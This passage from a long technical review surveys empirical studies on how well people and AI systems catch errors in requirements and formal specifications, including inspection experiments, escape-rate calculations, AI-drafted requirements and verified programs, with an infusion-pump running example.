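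The 2024 experiment did not settle whether familiarity with formal methods or the validity of the specification affects accuracy. Neither made a significant difference, but only seven participants rated their familiarity above the middle of the scale. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who had given up on the task, which may have raised the average. Most participants in both experiments were novices judging an abstract game. Engineers who review a specification for their own product should do better, but the more expert participants were overconfident, which is a reason to test this.

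### Reading requirements in restricted English

Pattern languages consist of English sentence templates, each with an exact meaning in logic. The templates look much like the "WHEN ... SHALL" requirements that Kiro drafts. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested whether people among the University of Freiburg's industrial and academic contacts interpreted the templates of one such language, HanforPL, according to their logical definitions.

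The researchers analysed answers from 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, to a set of 68 yes-or-no questions. Each question showed a requirement and a diagram of a system's behaviour over a few seconds, and asked whether the behaviour met the requirement. The 26 people with no training in HanforPL answered 75% correctly, and the ten with some training answered 79% correctly, a difference that could be due to chance.

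The errors clustered around a few phrases, and some of them would matter for the pump:

- "If R holds, then S holds as well" says nothing about what happens when R does not hold. But 36% of participants thought a system broke this rule if S was true without R. Someone with that reading would think that "if a large bubble is present, the pump is stopped" also forbids stopping for any other reason.
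- "Once R becomes satisfied" applies, in the logic, only when R changes from false to true. When R was true from the start, only 11–17% of the answers were correct, because most people assumed that it had just become true. If someone switched on the pump with a large bubble already at the sensor, a rule that began this way would not require it to stop, and most reviewers would believe that it did.
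- "If R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second" allows S to be true at the same moment as R. Only 47% accepted an example of this.

On the other hand, about nine in ten participants recognised that this last template requires S to hold only for a moment. A pump that stopped for an instant after a bubble had passed and then restarted could therefore satisfy it. But the participants could see a diagram of the brief response, while a reviewer with only the sentence would first have to imagine such a pump.

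Scores correlated strongly with experience in formal logic (0.65) but only weakly with experience in requirements engineering (0.23), and the weaker correlation could be due to chance. The best and worst participants both rated themselves highly in requirements engineering.

The 75% figure is a poor guide to accuracy on an ordinary document, because Henkel and colleagues chose many questions to probe edge cases. For the common template "it is always the case that R holds", 99% of the answers were correct. But real requirements contain more complicated conditions than R and S, which would make them harder to understand. More importantly, participants only had to understand what a sentence allows, whereas a reviewer also has to judge whether the requirement is the right one.

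### What the results imply for s and c

None of the reading studies measured s directly, because their participants judged whole specifications or single behaviours and did not search a document for errors. Their results make high values of s less plausible, since reviewers can't reliably catch an error in a requirement they have misread. The inspection experiments give rough values of 0.52 to 0.58 for c, with one reviewer, and 0.21 to 0.62 for s. The low value of s comes from professionals who reviewed without scenarios, and the high value assumes that design review is a fair substitute for specification review.

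The table shows the escape-rate model with these values. As in the original example, testing catches 80% of code errors and no specification errors, and validation catches 30% of each.

| Source of the review rates | s | c | Specification errors that escape | Code errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values in the original example | 0.60 | 0.60 | 28% | 5.6% |
| Uwano and colleagues, with design review in place of specification review | 0.62 | 0.58 | 27% | 5.9% |
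| Professionals with scenarios, and the same code reviewers | 0.38 | 0.58 | 43% | 5.9% |
| Professionals without scenarios, and the same code reviewers | 0.21 | 0.58 | 55% | 5.9% |
| Jones's averages for formal inspections | 0.78 | 0.85 | 15% | 2.1% |

Specification errors escape more often than code errors in every row, by a factor of about 4.5 to 9. With c at 0.58, s would have to be about 0.92 for the two rates to be equal. That is higher than the 74% of known errors found by the best single team in the requirements experiments, and higher than the 90% at the top of Jones's range for requirements inspections.

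The result depends much more on testing than on review. Using scenarios raises s from 0.21 to 0.38 and cuts the specification escape rate by about a fifth. If testing caught 76% of specification errors, as in the rough estimate from NASA's spacecraft, it would cut the rate by about three-quarters. If reviewers also used scenarios, about 10% of specification errors would escape, less than twice the rate for code errors. An organisation whose testers know how the product should behave may therefore gain more from their knowledge than from a better reading method.

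Advocates claim that specification review deserves most of the reviewers' time. With the original values, that holds unless people find code errors more than five times as fast as specification errors. The ten reviewers in Uwano's experiment found design and code errors at almost the same speed, which supports the claim. But if the professionals at Lucent used all the time they had, they found only about one requirements error per hour of individual reading without scenarios, and about two with them. Both rates are less than a fifth of 12 code errors an hour, which is low enough to reverse the advice. Some of this difference must come from the length of the documents, so the question remains open until someone times the same reviewers on requirements and code of similar size.

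An average value of s also hides large differences between errors. Reviewers who don't know that small bubbles add up would be unlikely to notice the pump's missing rule, whatever reading method they used. For safety-critical specifications, reviewers' knowledge of the domain could matter more than their reading method, but none of these experiments compared reviewers with and without that knowledge.

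## How people review AI-drafted requirements and code

People wrote all the specifications and designs in the inspection experiments. An AI draft might contain more or fewer errors than a human one, and reviewers might read it more or less carefully. These effects can cancel out. Suppose a human draft contains ten errors and reviewers find 38% of them, as the professionals with scenarios did, leaving about six. If an AI draft contains eight errors and reviewers find only 25%, six also remain.

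### Ratings of AI-drafted requirements

Most comparisons of AI and human requirements ask people to rate the documents, and the AI drafts usually do well. In *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, a study from the software firm Crowdbotics, Hymel and Johnson (2025) asked 50 people to describe software they wanted. GPT-4 turned each description into a list of requirements from a single prompt, and a freelance expert spent an hour writing one from the same description. The participants, who did not know which list was which, scored GPT-4's list 1.12 points higher out of ten for matching what they had in mind. Their ratings of completeness did not differ significantly between the two lists.

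The freelancers could not ask questions during the experiment, so they had to guess whenever a description was vague. Asking questions is much of an analyst's job. Nobody counted wrong or missing requirements, either. People can judge how well a document matches their idea, but they will not rate it lower for lacking a rule they have never thought of.

Other ratings have similar limits:

- *ReqInOne* (2025) compared specifications written by an AI agent with a human-written one. The version using GPT-4o scored 4.2 for internal consistency against 3.8 for the human specification, but only 3.2 against 3.0 for completeness.
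- *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025) describes an earlier comparison with five experts. ChatGPT's requirements came out as more consistent, correct and understandable than the experts', but also as more abstract. An abstract requirement may leave out the number that matters, such as how much air a pump may let through.
- In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), 26 people compared their own requirements with a language model's revisions. They rated the revisions as clearer and closer to what they meant. These ratings carry some weight because the authors knew their own intent, but a need that never occurred to them would be missing from both versions.

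In *ReqBrain* (2025), evaluators could not reliably tell from the wording whether a requirement was written by a person or by a specially trained model. Of the requirements they identified as human-written, 50.7% were.

Unterbusch, Frattini and colleagues used a more recent model, GPT-5.5, in *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026). Each of 31 practitioners described a system from their own field in a sentence or two, and the model wrote requirements for it while they waited. Each practitioner then rated ten of these requirements and ten from public datasets, without knowing that AI had written any of them. When asked whether they could imagine meeting such a requirement at work, their most common answer was "strongly agree" for the AI's requirements and "strongly disagree" for the public ones. The ratings differed partly because only the AI's requirements were about the participant's own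 kind of system.

Half of the requirements also contained a "smell", a wording pattern that can signal a problem, such as "user-friendly" or "if possible". The model had added these by design, and they made no clear difference to how confident practitioners felt about working from a requirement. Nobody had asked the participants to look for problems, so the result does not measure how well they can detect them, and many smells are harmless to readers who know the context. But "if possible" would be a problem in "the pump shall stop if possible", and confidence ratings like these might not reveal it.

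### Counts of wrong and missing requirements

Few researchers have counted the errors in AI-drafted requirements. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, Korn, Bartel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini write requirements from the code of two existing programs, a student-built app for hiring drivers and the desktop version of the Mattermost messaging service. Because the programs already existed, a requirement was wrong if it described something the program did not do. PhD students checked the requirements against the relevant code and judged 7 of 114 (6.1%) to be wrong.

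That error rate is low, but the model had the code to work from. An AI system that drafts a specification from one sentence has much less to work from. *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* (2025), a study at an IT consulting company, found that the completeness and precision of AI-written requirements depended heavily on the information in the input. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) found that models were generally reliable at well-defined tasks such as sorting user requests, but more likely to produce unsupported or incomplete output when writing requirements.

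Korn and colleagues also prompted the model to list requirements that the code did not meet. Evaluators judged that the programs already met 38 of the 41 requirements it listed (calculated from the paper's tables; the 73.8% in the paper's summary is a recall figure with a different denominator). The model received only part of the code at a time, which made it hard to identify what was missing. An engineer who used this method on an old infusion pump would probably get a good description of its existing rules but little help finding missing ones.

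Medicine has better counts of omissions because researchers can compare AI-drafted summaries with patients' records. According to *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues found omissions in 25 of 100 clinical summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro and invented content in two. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes found six omissions and one invention. Physicians in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* also reported missing or confusing information more often than invented content.

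If AI-drafted requirements have the same pattern, most of their errors are the kind reviewers find hardest to see. But people leave things out too. The researchers who audited the discharge notes checked each of the six omissions against notes that six physicians had written by hand, and found that the physicians had left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases. The researchers took this as a sign that the items were not critical. It also means that a count of omissions in AI drafts is hard to interpret without the same count for human drafts.

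### AI-drafted hazard analyses

In safety-critical engineering, many requirements come from a hazard analysis. One widely used method is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which works from the harm back to the behaviour that could cause it. For the pump, it might go like this:

1. Loss: a patient is injured or dies.
2. Hazard: the pump delivers a dangerous amount of air.
3. Unsafe control action: the controller keeps the motor running while small bubbles add up to more than the safe total. To find such cases, engineers take each command and ask what happens if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
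4. Safety constraint: the controller must stop the motor before the air delivered in 15 minutes reaches 1,000 microlitres.

The constraint then becomes a requirement. If nobody thinks of the case in step 3, it gets no constraint, requirement or test. A reviewer who compared the requirements with the hazard analysis would not notice the gap, because every listed hazard would have a matching requirement.

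STPA is slow and repetitive, so engineers have begun to use language models for it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model proposes a wide range of hazards and the engineer judges them. This works well for the hazards the model lists, because an engineer can quickly reject an absurd one, but it is less helpful for finding hazards the model missed.

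In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested their software on real STPA models built by engineers and researchers, and report high accuracy. Comparing a language model's output with an existing analysis is a good way to test whether the model can reproduce what engineers already know, but it cannot reveal a hazard that both the engineers and the model missed.

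*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI-assisted hazard analysis tool. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis, a report emailed before validation errors are resolved, and a model call that the tool doesn't log. Safeguards against these would make it easier to trust the record of how the tool produced an analysis, but would not make the list of hazards more complete.

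### Users checking an agent's plan

Like a specification, an AI agent's plan gives people a chance to correct it before anything happens. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, recruited 248 people online to supervise an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than today's. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency or booking a flight, and then carried it out in a simulation. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the assistant's actions, do both or do neither. They said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution.

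Three of the six plans were flawed. By the researchers' scoring, 3–27% of each group judged those plans correctly, while 41–83% judged the execution correctly. The scoring exaggerates this gap, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that a plan is harder to check than its result. The researchers had asked whether a plan could produce a correct outcome, but they counted any trust in a flawed plan as a mistake. The flawed plan for paying a credit card bill produced a correct outcome 78% of the time without any help from users, so most people who trusted it had reason to.

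The currency task allows a fairer comparison. The user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both into a single step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it left out one of the exchanges. The task failed for all 127 participants who could not edit the plan.

| | Could not intervene | Could correct the assistant's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusted the flawed plan | 11% | 20% |
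| Distrusted the failed execution | 48% | 44% |

People were two to four times as likely to be suspicious after seeing the plan carried out as they were before. This may be partly because the flaw was unusually hard to spot in the written plan. The plan made sense in ordinary English, and to see the problem, participants had to remember a rule about the tool from their tutorial. Even after seeing the plan carried out, more than half trusted an execution that had left out one of the two transactions.

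Seeing the result helped participants less in the task about a holiday in Japan. The plan was sound, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Among participants who could not intervene, the outcome was correct only 6% of the time, and 37% correctly judged whether it was right. A wrong itinerary can look plausible on its own, so participants had to compare it with the 11 details in the request.

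Reviewers also introduced errors. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their changes slightly improved the plan for the currency task but made each of the three good plans worse on average. An engineer who edits requirements for a familiar product should do better than a crowd worker, but the edited version still needs to be checked.

### Looking for problems in AI-drafted requirements

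The nearest equivalent for requirements is another part of the experiment by Korn and colleagues, in which they had the model add a smell to 33 of its requirements. Evaluators looked for smells from a list of 14 types. After three rounds of review, 30 of the 33 requirements (91%) had at least one smell label, and 20 had the intended label.

The 91% detection rate is far above the rates in ordinary requirements inspections, but the task was easier. The evaluators had a list of what to look for, read only about 30 short requirements each, and may have recognised some as altered versions of requirements they had already accepted. The 91% also depended on a final round in which two researchers settled disagreements. Before that, pairs of evaluators agreed only a little more often than by chance (a kappa of 0.213, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The final labels also included smells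 in 38 of the 155 requirements that the model was meant to write without any.

Smells are visible in the sentence itself, unlike a wrong value or a missing rule. No one appears to have planted wrong values in AI-drafted requirements, or deleted rules from them, and counted how many of these errors engineers found.

### An analogue from medicine

Physicians who check AI-drafted replies to patients do a comparable job. They are responsible for fluent text they did not write, and a mistake in it could hurt someone. A 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues measured how many errors physicians missed in such replies and found that they caught omissions about as often as other errors. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors.

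According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, a catch rate of 25–35%. The trade magazine Medical Economics reported that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Physicians sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts unedited, so they edited at least another 20% and still left the error in. A record of edits is therefore poor evidence that someone has checked a document. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

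The analogy is loose because a reply to a patient is short and routine, while a requirements inspection is a formal task with time set aside for it. If reviewers caught 25–35% of specification errors, 46–53% would escape in the earlier model. About 7% of code errors would escape if reviewers caught 52%, the share of deviations that individual developers found in AI-generated banking code. As before, most of the difference comes from testing.

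Other clinicians have done much better. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians who correct a dictated note know what they said. In the experiment with discharge notes, five of the six physicians removed the only invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, and the least experienced physician left it in. These results suggest that people can correct AI drafts well when they know independently what the draft should contain.

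### ChatGPT as an inspector's assistant

Broccia and colleagues tested AI as an assistant to people inspecting requirements. They adapted the documents from an earlier study and planted extra smells in them. The documents were not AI-drafted, so the results apply to AI help during inspection, not to AI authorship.

Thirty-four computer engineering undergraduates at the University of Florence inspected specifications for two video games, Arkanoid (40 requirements, 21 smells) and Snake (39 requirements, 19 smells). The smells ranged from vague words to requirements with contradictory numbers. For each requirement, the students marked which smell it had, if any, and whether the smell was likely to cause a misunderstanding. They had attended a lesson on inspection, could consult written definitions, and had no time limit.

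The experiment had a crossover design, so every student worked both with and without ChatGPT. Half inspected Arkanoid with ChatGPT and, a week later, Snake without it. The other half had ChatGPT only for Snake. The researchers gave each student an F1 score, which combines the share of smells the student found with the share of the student's reports that were correct. A student who found half of the smells, and was right in half of the reports, would score 0.5.

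Students scored about 8% lower with ChatGPT. The 95% credible intervals (the range of plausible averages for each condition) overlap, so the evidence that ChatGPT lowered scores is suggestive but not firm. ChatGPT made no significant difference to how long students took or how well they judged which smells were harmful. The students used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in May 2025, and current models might give better advice.

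Students did better in the second session, by about 12% if they had started without ChatGPT and about 7% if they had started with it. Broccia and colleagues suggest that relying on ChatGPT early on slowed the students' learning. That is plausible but hard to confirm with this design. Each group switched conditions between sessions, so the difference in improvement could also come from the immediate effect of gaining or losing ChatGPT, and separating the two depends on the statistical model's assumptions. Everyone also inspected Snake second, and it may have been the easier document.

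Broccia and colleagues suspect that students handed part of the work to ChatGPT. This could easily lower their scores, since Shefa and colleagues found that models checking requirements were better at avoiding false alarms than at detecting real problems. A student who assumed that a requirement was fine because ChatGPT flagged no problem would miss the errors ChatGPT missed. But the students reported only how many requirements they had used ChatGPT for, not which of its answers they had accepted, so over-reliance remains a guess. Experienced inspectors might also use ChatGPT more critically.

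### Whether automation bias is stronger for prose

Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which people accept a wrong suggestion from the machine, such as a pump threshold that is ten times too high. It can also cause errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, as with the missing limit on cumulative air.

Code seems to offer some protection because people can run it, and a crash may stop a reviewer who was about to approve it. The currency task supports this, since many people who had trusted the plan became suspicious when they saw what it produced.

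But running code can also create false confidence. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), notes that programmers who write a change have to understand the code first. When an AI-written change arrives with all its tests passing, the reviewer doesn't have to understand it. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand a mechanism. Passing tests could therefore make a reviewer less careful, particularly if AI also wrote the tests.

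There is little evidence that people trust text more because a machine wrote it. The physicians who checked AI-drafted replies caught 25–35% of the errors, and professionals who inspected human-written requirements caught 21–38%. The tasks were too different for a proper comparison, but the low rate for AI drafts can be explained without assuming extra trust in AI. In Hymel and Johnson's experiment, participants rated documents they believed a person had written 8.5 out of ten on average, and those they attributed to AI 7.4. Either they judged AI more harshly or they assumed that the weaker documents came from it, and neither suggests undue trust.

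People also reject many AI drafts in daily work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted. Better prompts had raised the figure from 12% to 20%, so the professionals were evidently paying some attention to quality. But the danger in a specification is usually a single wrong sentence, and finding one in a good draft is harder than rejecting a poor draft.

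Researchers could test whether automation bias is stronger for prose requirements than for code by giving each engineer both, with matching errors, and telling half the engineers that AI wrote them. Without such a test, there is no good reason to assume that the bias is stronger for prose.

Automation bias could still do more damage in specification review. If it reduced the share of errors that reviewers catch from 60% to 40% for both specifications and code in the earlier model, the escape rate for specification errors would rise from 28% to 42%. The rate for code errors would rise from 5.6% to 8.4%, because testing would still catch most of the errors that reviewers miss.

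## When a proof succeeds against the wrong formal specification

Formal specifications avoid the ambiguity of prose, and a computer can check code against them for every possible input. AI systems now write both the specifications and the proofs. But a proof only compares the code with the specification, so it cannot show that the specification matches the intent. The protection a proof offers therefore depends on how often AI-written formal specifications fail to match the intent, and on whether those errors can be detected.

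### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A formal specification for one function usually has two parts. The precondition states what must be true of the input, and the postcondition states how the output must relate to the input. In the Java Modeling Language, a notation for Java programs, programmers write the two parts as "requires" and "ensures" clauses beside the code. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes how a verifier uses them:

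1. The verifier translates the program and its specification into a list of logical statements called proof obligations.
2. An SMT solver tries to prove each obligation for every possible input and every path through the code.
3. If the solver proves them all, the verifier accepts the program.

A proof is much stronger than testing the infusion pump with three bubbles, because it covers every possible sequence of bubbles. Suppose engineers translate the pump's two requirements into logic and prove that the code meets them. The proof guarantees that the pump stops for any single bubble of 100 microlitres or more, and that it keeps running however many 80-microlitre bubbles go by.

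In the escape-rate model, a complete proof therefore acts like near-perfect testing. Almost no code errors escape, but specification errors escape as often as before.

A proof also guarantees nothing about inputs that break the precondition. In the worst case, the assumptions contradict each other, so no input can satisfy them and any conclusion follows. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from a set of mathematics problems. The formal statement assumed that N was the smallest period of a repeating sequence, meaning that no smaller number was a period. But under the definition it used, 0 was a period of every sequence. No N could meet the assumption, so a prover could prove the statement from the contradiction alone, without solving the intended problem.

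The checking software can have bugs too. At least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug in Lean, a language for writing statements and proofs that a computer can check. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

### A sorting function that returns an empty list

Sorting a list of numbers is a simple task, but it is easy to specify wrongly. An obvious postcondition is that the output must be in ascending order:

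for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so a verifier would accept the function for every input. The table adds conditions one at a time and shows what could still go wrong for the input [3, 1, 2].

| Conditions so far | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [ ] |
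| It also has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Every number in it also appears in the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| Each number appears as often in it as in the input | None; only [1, 2, 3] passes |

The last condition requires the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning the same numbers in a possibly different order. The formula must include this condition because a verifier checks only what the formula states, whereas a programmer would infer it from the word "sort."

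Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, discuss a harder variant, in which the function sorts only the numbers at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on. Their specification has three conditions: the output is a permutation of the input, the other positions are unchanged, and the selected positions are in order. Without the permutation condition, a function could turn [2, 1, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10] into [0, 1, 3, 0, 8, 9, 0] and still pass.

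### Specifications for programs that may be wrong

Many studies of AI-written specifications use programs that are known to work. A model can then succeed by describing what the code does, which doesn't help an engineer find out whether the code is right. In October 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the more realistic case, in which the code is not known to work, in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*

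One study used 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems; 500 of the programs were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models received each problem description together with a program, but no hint about whether the program worked. The models wrote specifications in ACSL, a specification language for C, and the verifier Frama-C tried to prove that each program met its specification. A correct program should pass this check against a faithful specification, and an incorrect one should fail.

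An incorrect program can also fail because the specification is bad. To separate these cases, the researchers ran each incorrect program on up to 40 test inputs with known answers, while checking it against the specification as it ran. They then put the specifications into five classes:

- **Correct:** the specification describes the requirement, and the program fails.
- **Wrong:** the program fails, but the specification doesn't match the requirement.
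- **Misled:** the program passes because the specification follows the program's mistake.
- **Weak:** the program passes because the specification is too loose to expose the mistake.
- **Other:** the method could not classify the specification reliably.

| Result for the 903 incorrect programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications in valid ACSL | 727 | 490 | 513 |
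| Correct | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Misled | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Other | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Valid specifications that an incorrect program passed | 4.5% | 16.9% | 13.5% |

Each model wrote a specification classed as correct for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs. Most of the failures were harmless in the sense that the verifier still rejected the program or the specification. The dangerous cases are the 33 to 83 incorrect programs per model that were proved against the specification the model wrote.

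The strength of a proof as evidence also depends on how many correct programs pass. Of the 500 correct programs, 126 passed under GPT-5.5's specifications and 73 under GPT-5.4-mini's. By these counts, 21% of the programs that passed under GPT-5.5's specifications were wrong, compared with 53% under GPT-5.4-mini's. These shares are high partly because nearly two-thirds of the programs in the benchmark were incorrect. If only one program in ten were incorrect and the pass rates stayed the same, the shares would be about 1.6% and 6.5%. A proof against either model's specification would then be useful evidence, but it would not justify skipping other checks.

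Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for all three models, though only narrowly for DeepSeek. One contest problem shows how a specification can come to follow the code. It asks for the number of cells in a diamond that grows by one layer at a time, and a correct program returned 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and the proof succeeded at once. When it was also given the problem description, it defined the shape layer by layer, as the description did. That specification was arguably more faithful, but the verifier could not prove that the layers added up to the formula.

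If the program had contained the wrong formula, a specification that copied it would still have led to a proof. This is a common-cause error like the pump's, but the mistake spreads in the opposite direction, from the code to the specification. A high success rate on correct programs can therefore be misleading. Across the three models, 22.7% of specifications led to a proof when the models saw only the code, 18.5% when they saw the code and the requirement, and 9.3% when they saw only the requirement and the function's name and inputs.

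### Whether stronger models write more faithful specifications

GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the three models, and incorrect programs passed its specifications least often. The clearest evidence that this reflects better specifications comes from the simplest programs, which have no branches or loops. Similar numbers of correct programs passed the two OpenAI models' specifications (31 of 48 for GPT-5.5 and 29 of 48 for GPT-5.4-mini), but 9 of 72 incorrect programs passed GPT-5.5's, compared with 29 of 72 for GPT-5.4-mini's.

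The results for complicated programs are less informative because the verifier rejected nearly all of them, whether or not they were correct. Under GPT-5.5's specifications, no incorrect program with nested loops passed, but only 5 of 172 correct ones did.

GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher share of specifications classed as correct than the other two models, at 26.0% against 24.6% and 24.3%. This comparison is doubtful because 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications were unclassified. GPT-5.5 tended to write more elaborate specifications, with extra definitions that the testing method could not handle, and some of these specifications may have been faithful. When people examined 50 of its specifications, they judged 15 correct and left two unclassified, while the automated method judged seven correct and left 13 unclassified. If the unclassified cases in the full set broke down in the same way, GPT-5.5's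 share would rise from 26% to about 47%, while the other two models' shares would stay below 30%. This is a rough calculation from a small sample, which contained an unusually large number of specifications that incorrect programs had passed.

The classification could err in the other direction, because a specification could count as correct even if it accepted more than half of the wrong answers in the tests and rejected right answers as well. But for all three models, the people who checked the samples classed more specifications as correct than the automated method did, so this leniency probably did not inflate the totals much.

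Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning mode to get concise answers. Step-by-step reasoning usually helps with working out what a contest problem requires and noticing that a program does something else, so the result is a poor estimate of what the best current models can do at full effort. It is better evidence that a model that reads the code first may write the code's mistake into the specification. Asking the models to revise their drafts helped GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse after revising.

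The models judged programs better without formal logic. The researchers compared their formal method with HoarePrompt, in which a model describes in ordinary language what is true at each point in a program and then decides whether the program meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the incorrect ones. The formal method accepted 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the incorrect ones.

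The paper reports a balanced accuracy of 0.91 for HoarePrompt and 0.26 for the formal method, where guessing would score 0.5. These scores exaggerate the gap, because the paper counted the formal method's rejection of an incorrect program as a success only if the specification was also classed as correct. If every rejection of an incorrect program counts, the formal method scores about 0.61. It still rejects three-quarters of the correct programs, so a failed proof is weak evidence that the code is wrong.

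### Other tests of generated program specifications

*VeriContest* (2026) compares how well models write code, specifications and proofs for 1,006 contest problems in the programming language Rust. The best of ten models wrote correct code from a prose description 97.5% of the time and a correct specification 57.2% of the time. It wrote a successful proof 13.8% of the time, and produced all three together for 6.8% of the problems.

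This affects the estimate of risk as well as the escape rate. The earlier calculation assumed ten code errors for every specification error. If AI-generated formal specifications fail 43% of the time and code fails 2.5% of the time, a project could begin with many more faulty specifications than faulty functions. Some of those specification failures may be harmless, since a specification that the verifier cannot parse will not mislead anyone. Contest problems also have unusually precise descriptions, which helps the model write both specifications and code.

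Yang and colleagues tried to measure the quality of specifications without needing a proof about a whole program. They used 164 small programming problems, each with ten incorrect input-output pairs and, on average, about 756 correct ones. They produced the incorrect pairs by making small changes to a working program. A good specification should accept all the correct pairs and none of the incorrect ones. A language model tried to prove that a specification accepted each correct pair, and did the same for any incorrect pair it had flagged as allowed.

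Of six models from 2025 or earlier, Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 46 successful specifications (28%), and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, with two. Gemini's other specifications were not necessarily wrong, because even with specifications that human experts had written and reviewed, it could prove acceptance of all the correct pairs for only 50 of the 164. By this measure, Gemini's own specifications came close to the human ones, and most of the difficulty was in the proofs.

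Several other projects from 2026 treat acceptance by a verifier as only part of the test. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* evaluates separately whether models preserve a program's intended behaviour and whether the result verifies. The subtitle of the VeriAct paper refers to "correct and complete" specifications "beyond verifiability". *Verus-SpecGym* is an environment for testing how well AI agents translate prose into specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust. *VerusEval* evaluates AI-written Verus specifications on more than whether the verifier accepts them.

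### Unfaithful statements in mathematics

Mathematicians who use Lean face the same problem. The formal statement of a theorem corresponds to the specification, and the proof to the program. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection from Google DeepMind and other contributors of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open research problems. People wrote the early entries by hand, while most recent ones involved AI tools. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended mathematics:

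| What went wrong | Corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The translator misrepresented the text | 140 | The Lean version left out a condition that the text included |
| The translator overlooked how Lean defines something | 103 | A definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, but Lean also counts the zeros above the highest power, so no polynomial qualified |
| The text left a convention unstated | 23 | The question concerned only sufficiently large numbers |
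| The problem changed as people repeated it | 15 | One version of a problem dropped "at most" from a condition |
| The translator misread Lean's syntax | 9 | Misplaced brackets compared each ratio with infinity instead of the limit of the ratios |
| The source was mathematically wrong | 1 | Erdős Problem 728 left out a limit that made the question interesting |

In 252 of the 291 cases (87%), the original text was accurate and explicit, so a careful reviewer could have found the error by comparing the two versions. In the other 39, the original text was incomplete or wrong. The share of incomplete or wrong sources would probably be larger for software, where the source may be a one-line prompt instead of a published mathematical problem.

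These are only the errors that someone noticed. An audit of 100 statements from the collection, none of them open problems, found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven had small changes that left the problem at least as hard, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than they should have been. This number is worrying because the collection requires review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. But it doesn't show what share of errors reviewers miss, because nobody counted the ones they caught before the statements went in.

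Proof attempts exposed many of the errors. DeepMind regularly runs its AlphaProof system on the collection to look for proofs and disproofs, and people inspect what it finds. Most results reveal a faulty statement rather than settle a problem. Contributors also add and prove small facts that should follow from a new definition, such as that a particular example satisfies it. A definition of odd coefficients that no polynomial satisfied would immediately fail such a test.

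### Defects in mathematics benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to measure AI provers. Their automated tools raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the collections, which contain about 10,000 problems in total, and proved that 398 of them were real defects. Both totals include duplicates because several versions share the same problems. Half of the 398 came from one collection that declared statements as axioms, which allows a prover to cite a statement as its own proof.

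Many warnings concerned arithmetic. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula that looks right to a mathematician can therefore mean something else. A pump's specification could contain the same kind of mistake. If "limit minus air delivered" cannot go below zero, a condition that requires a negative value will never be true.

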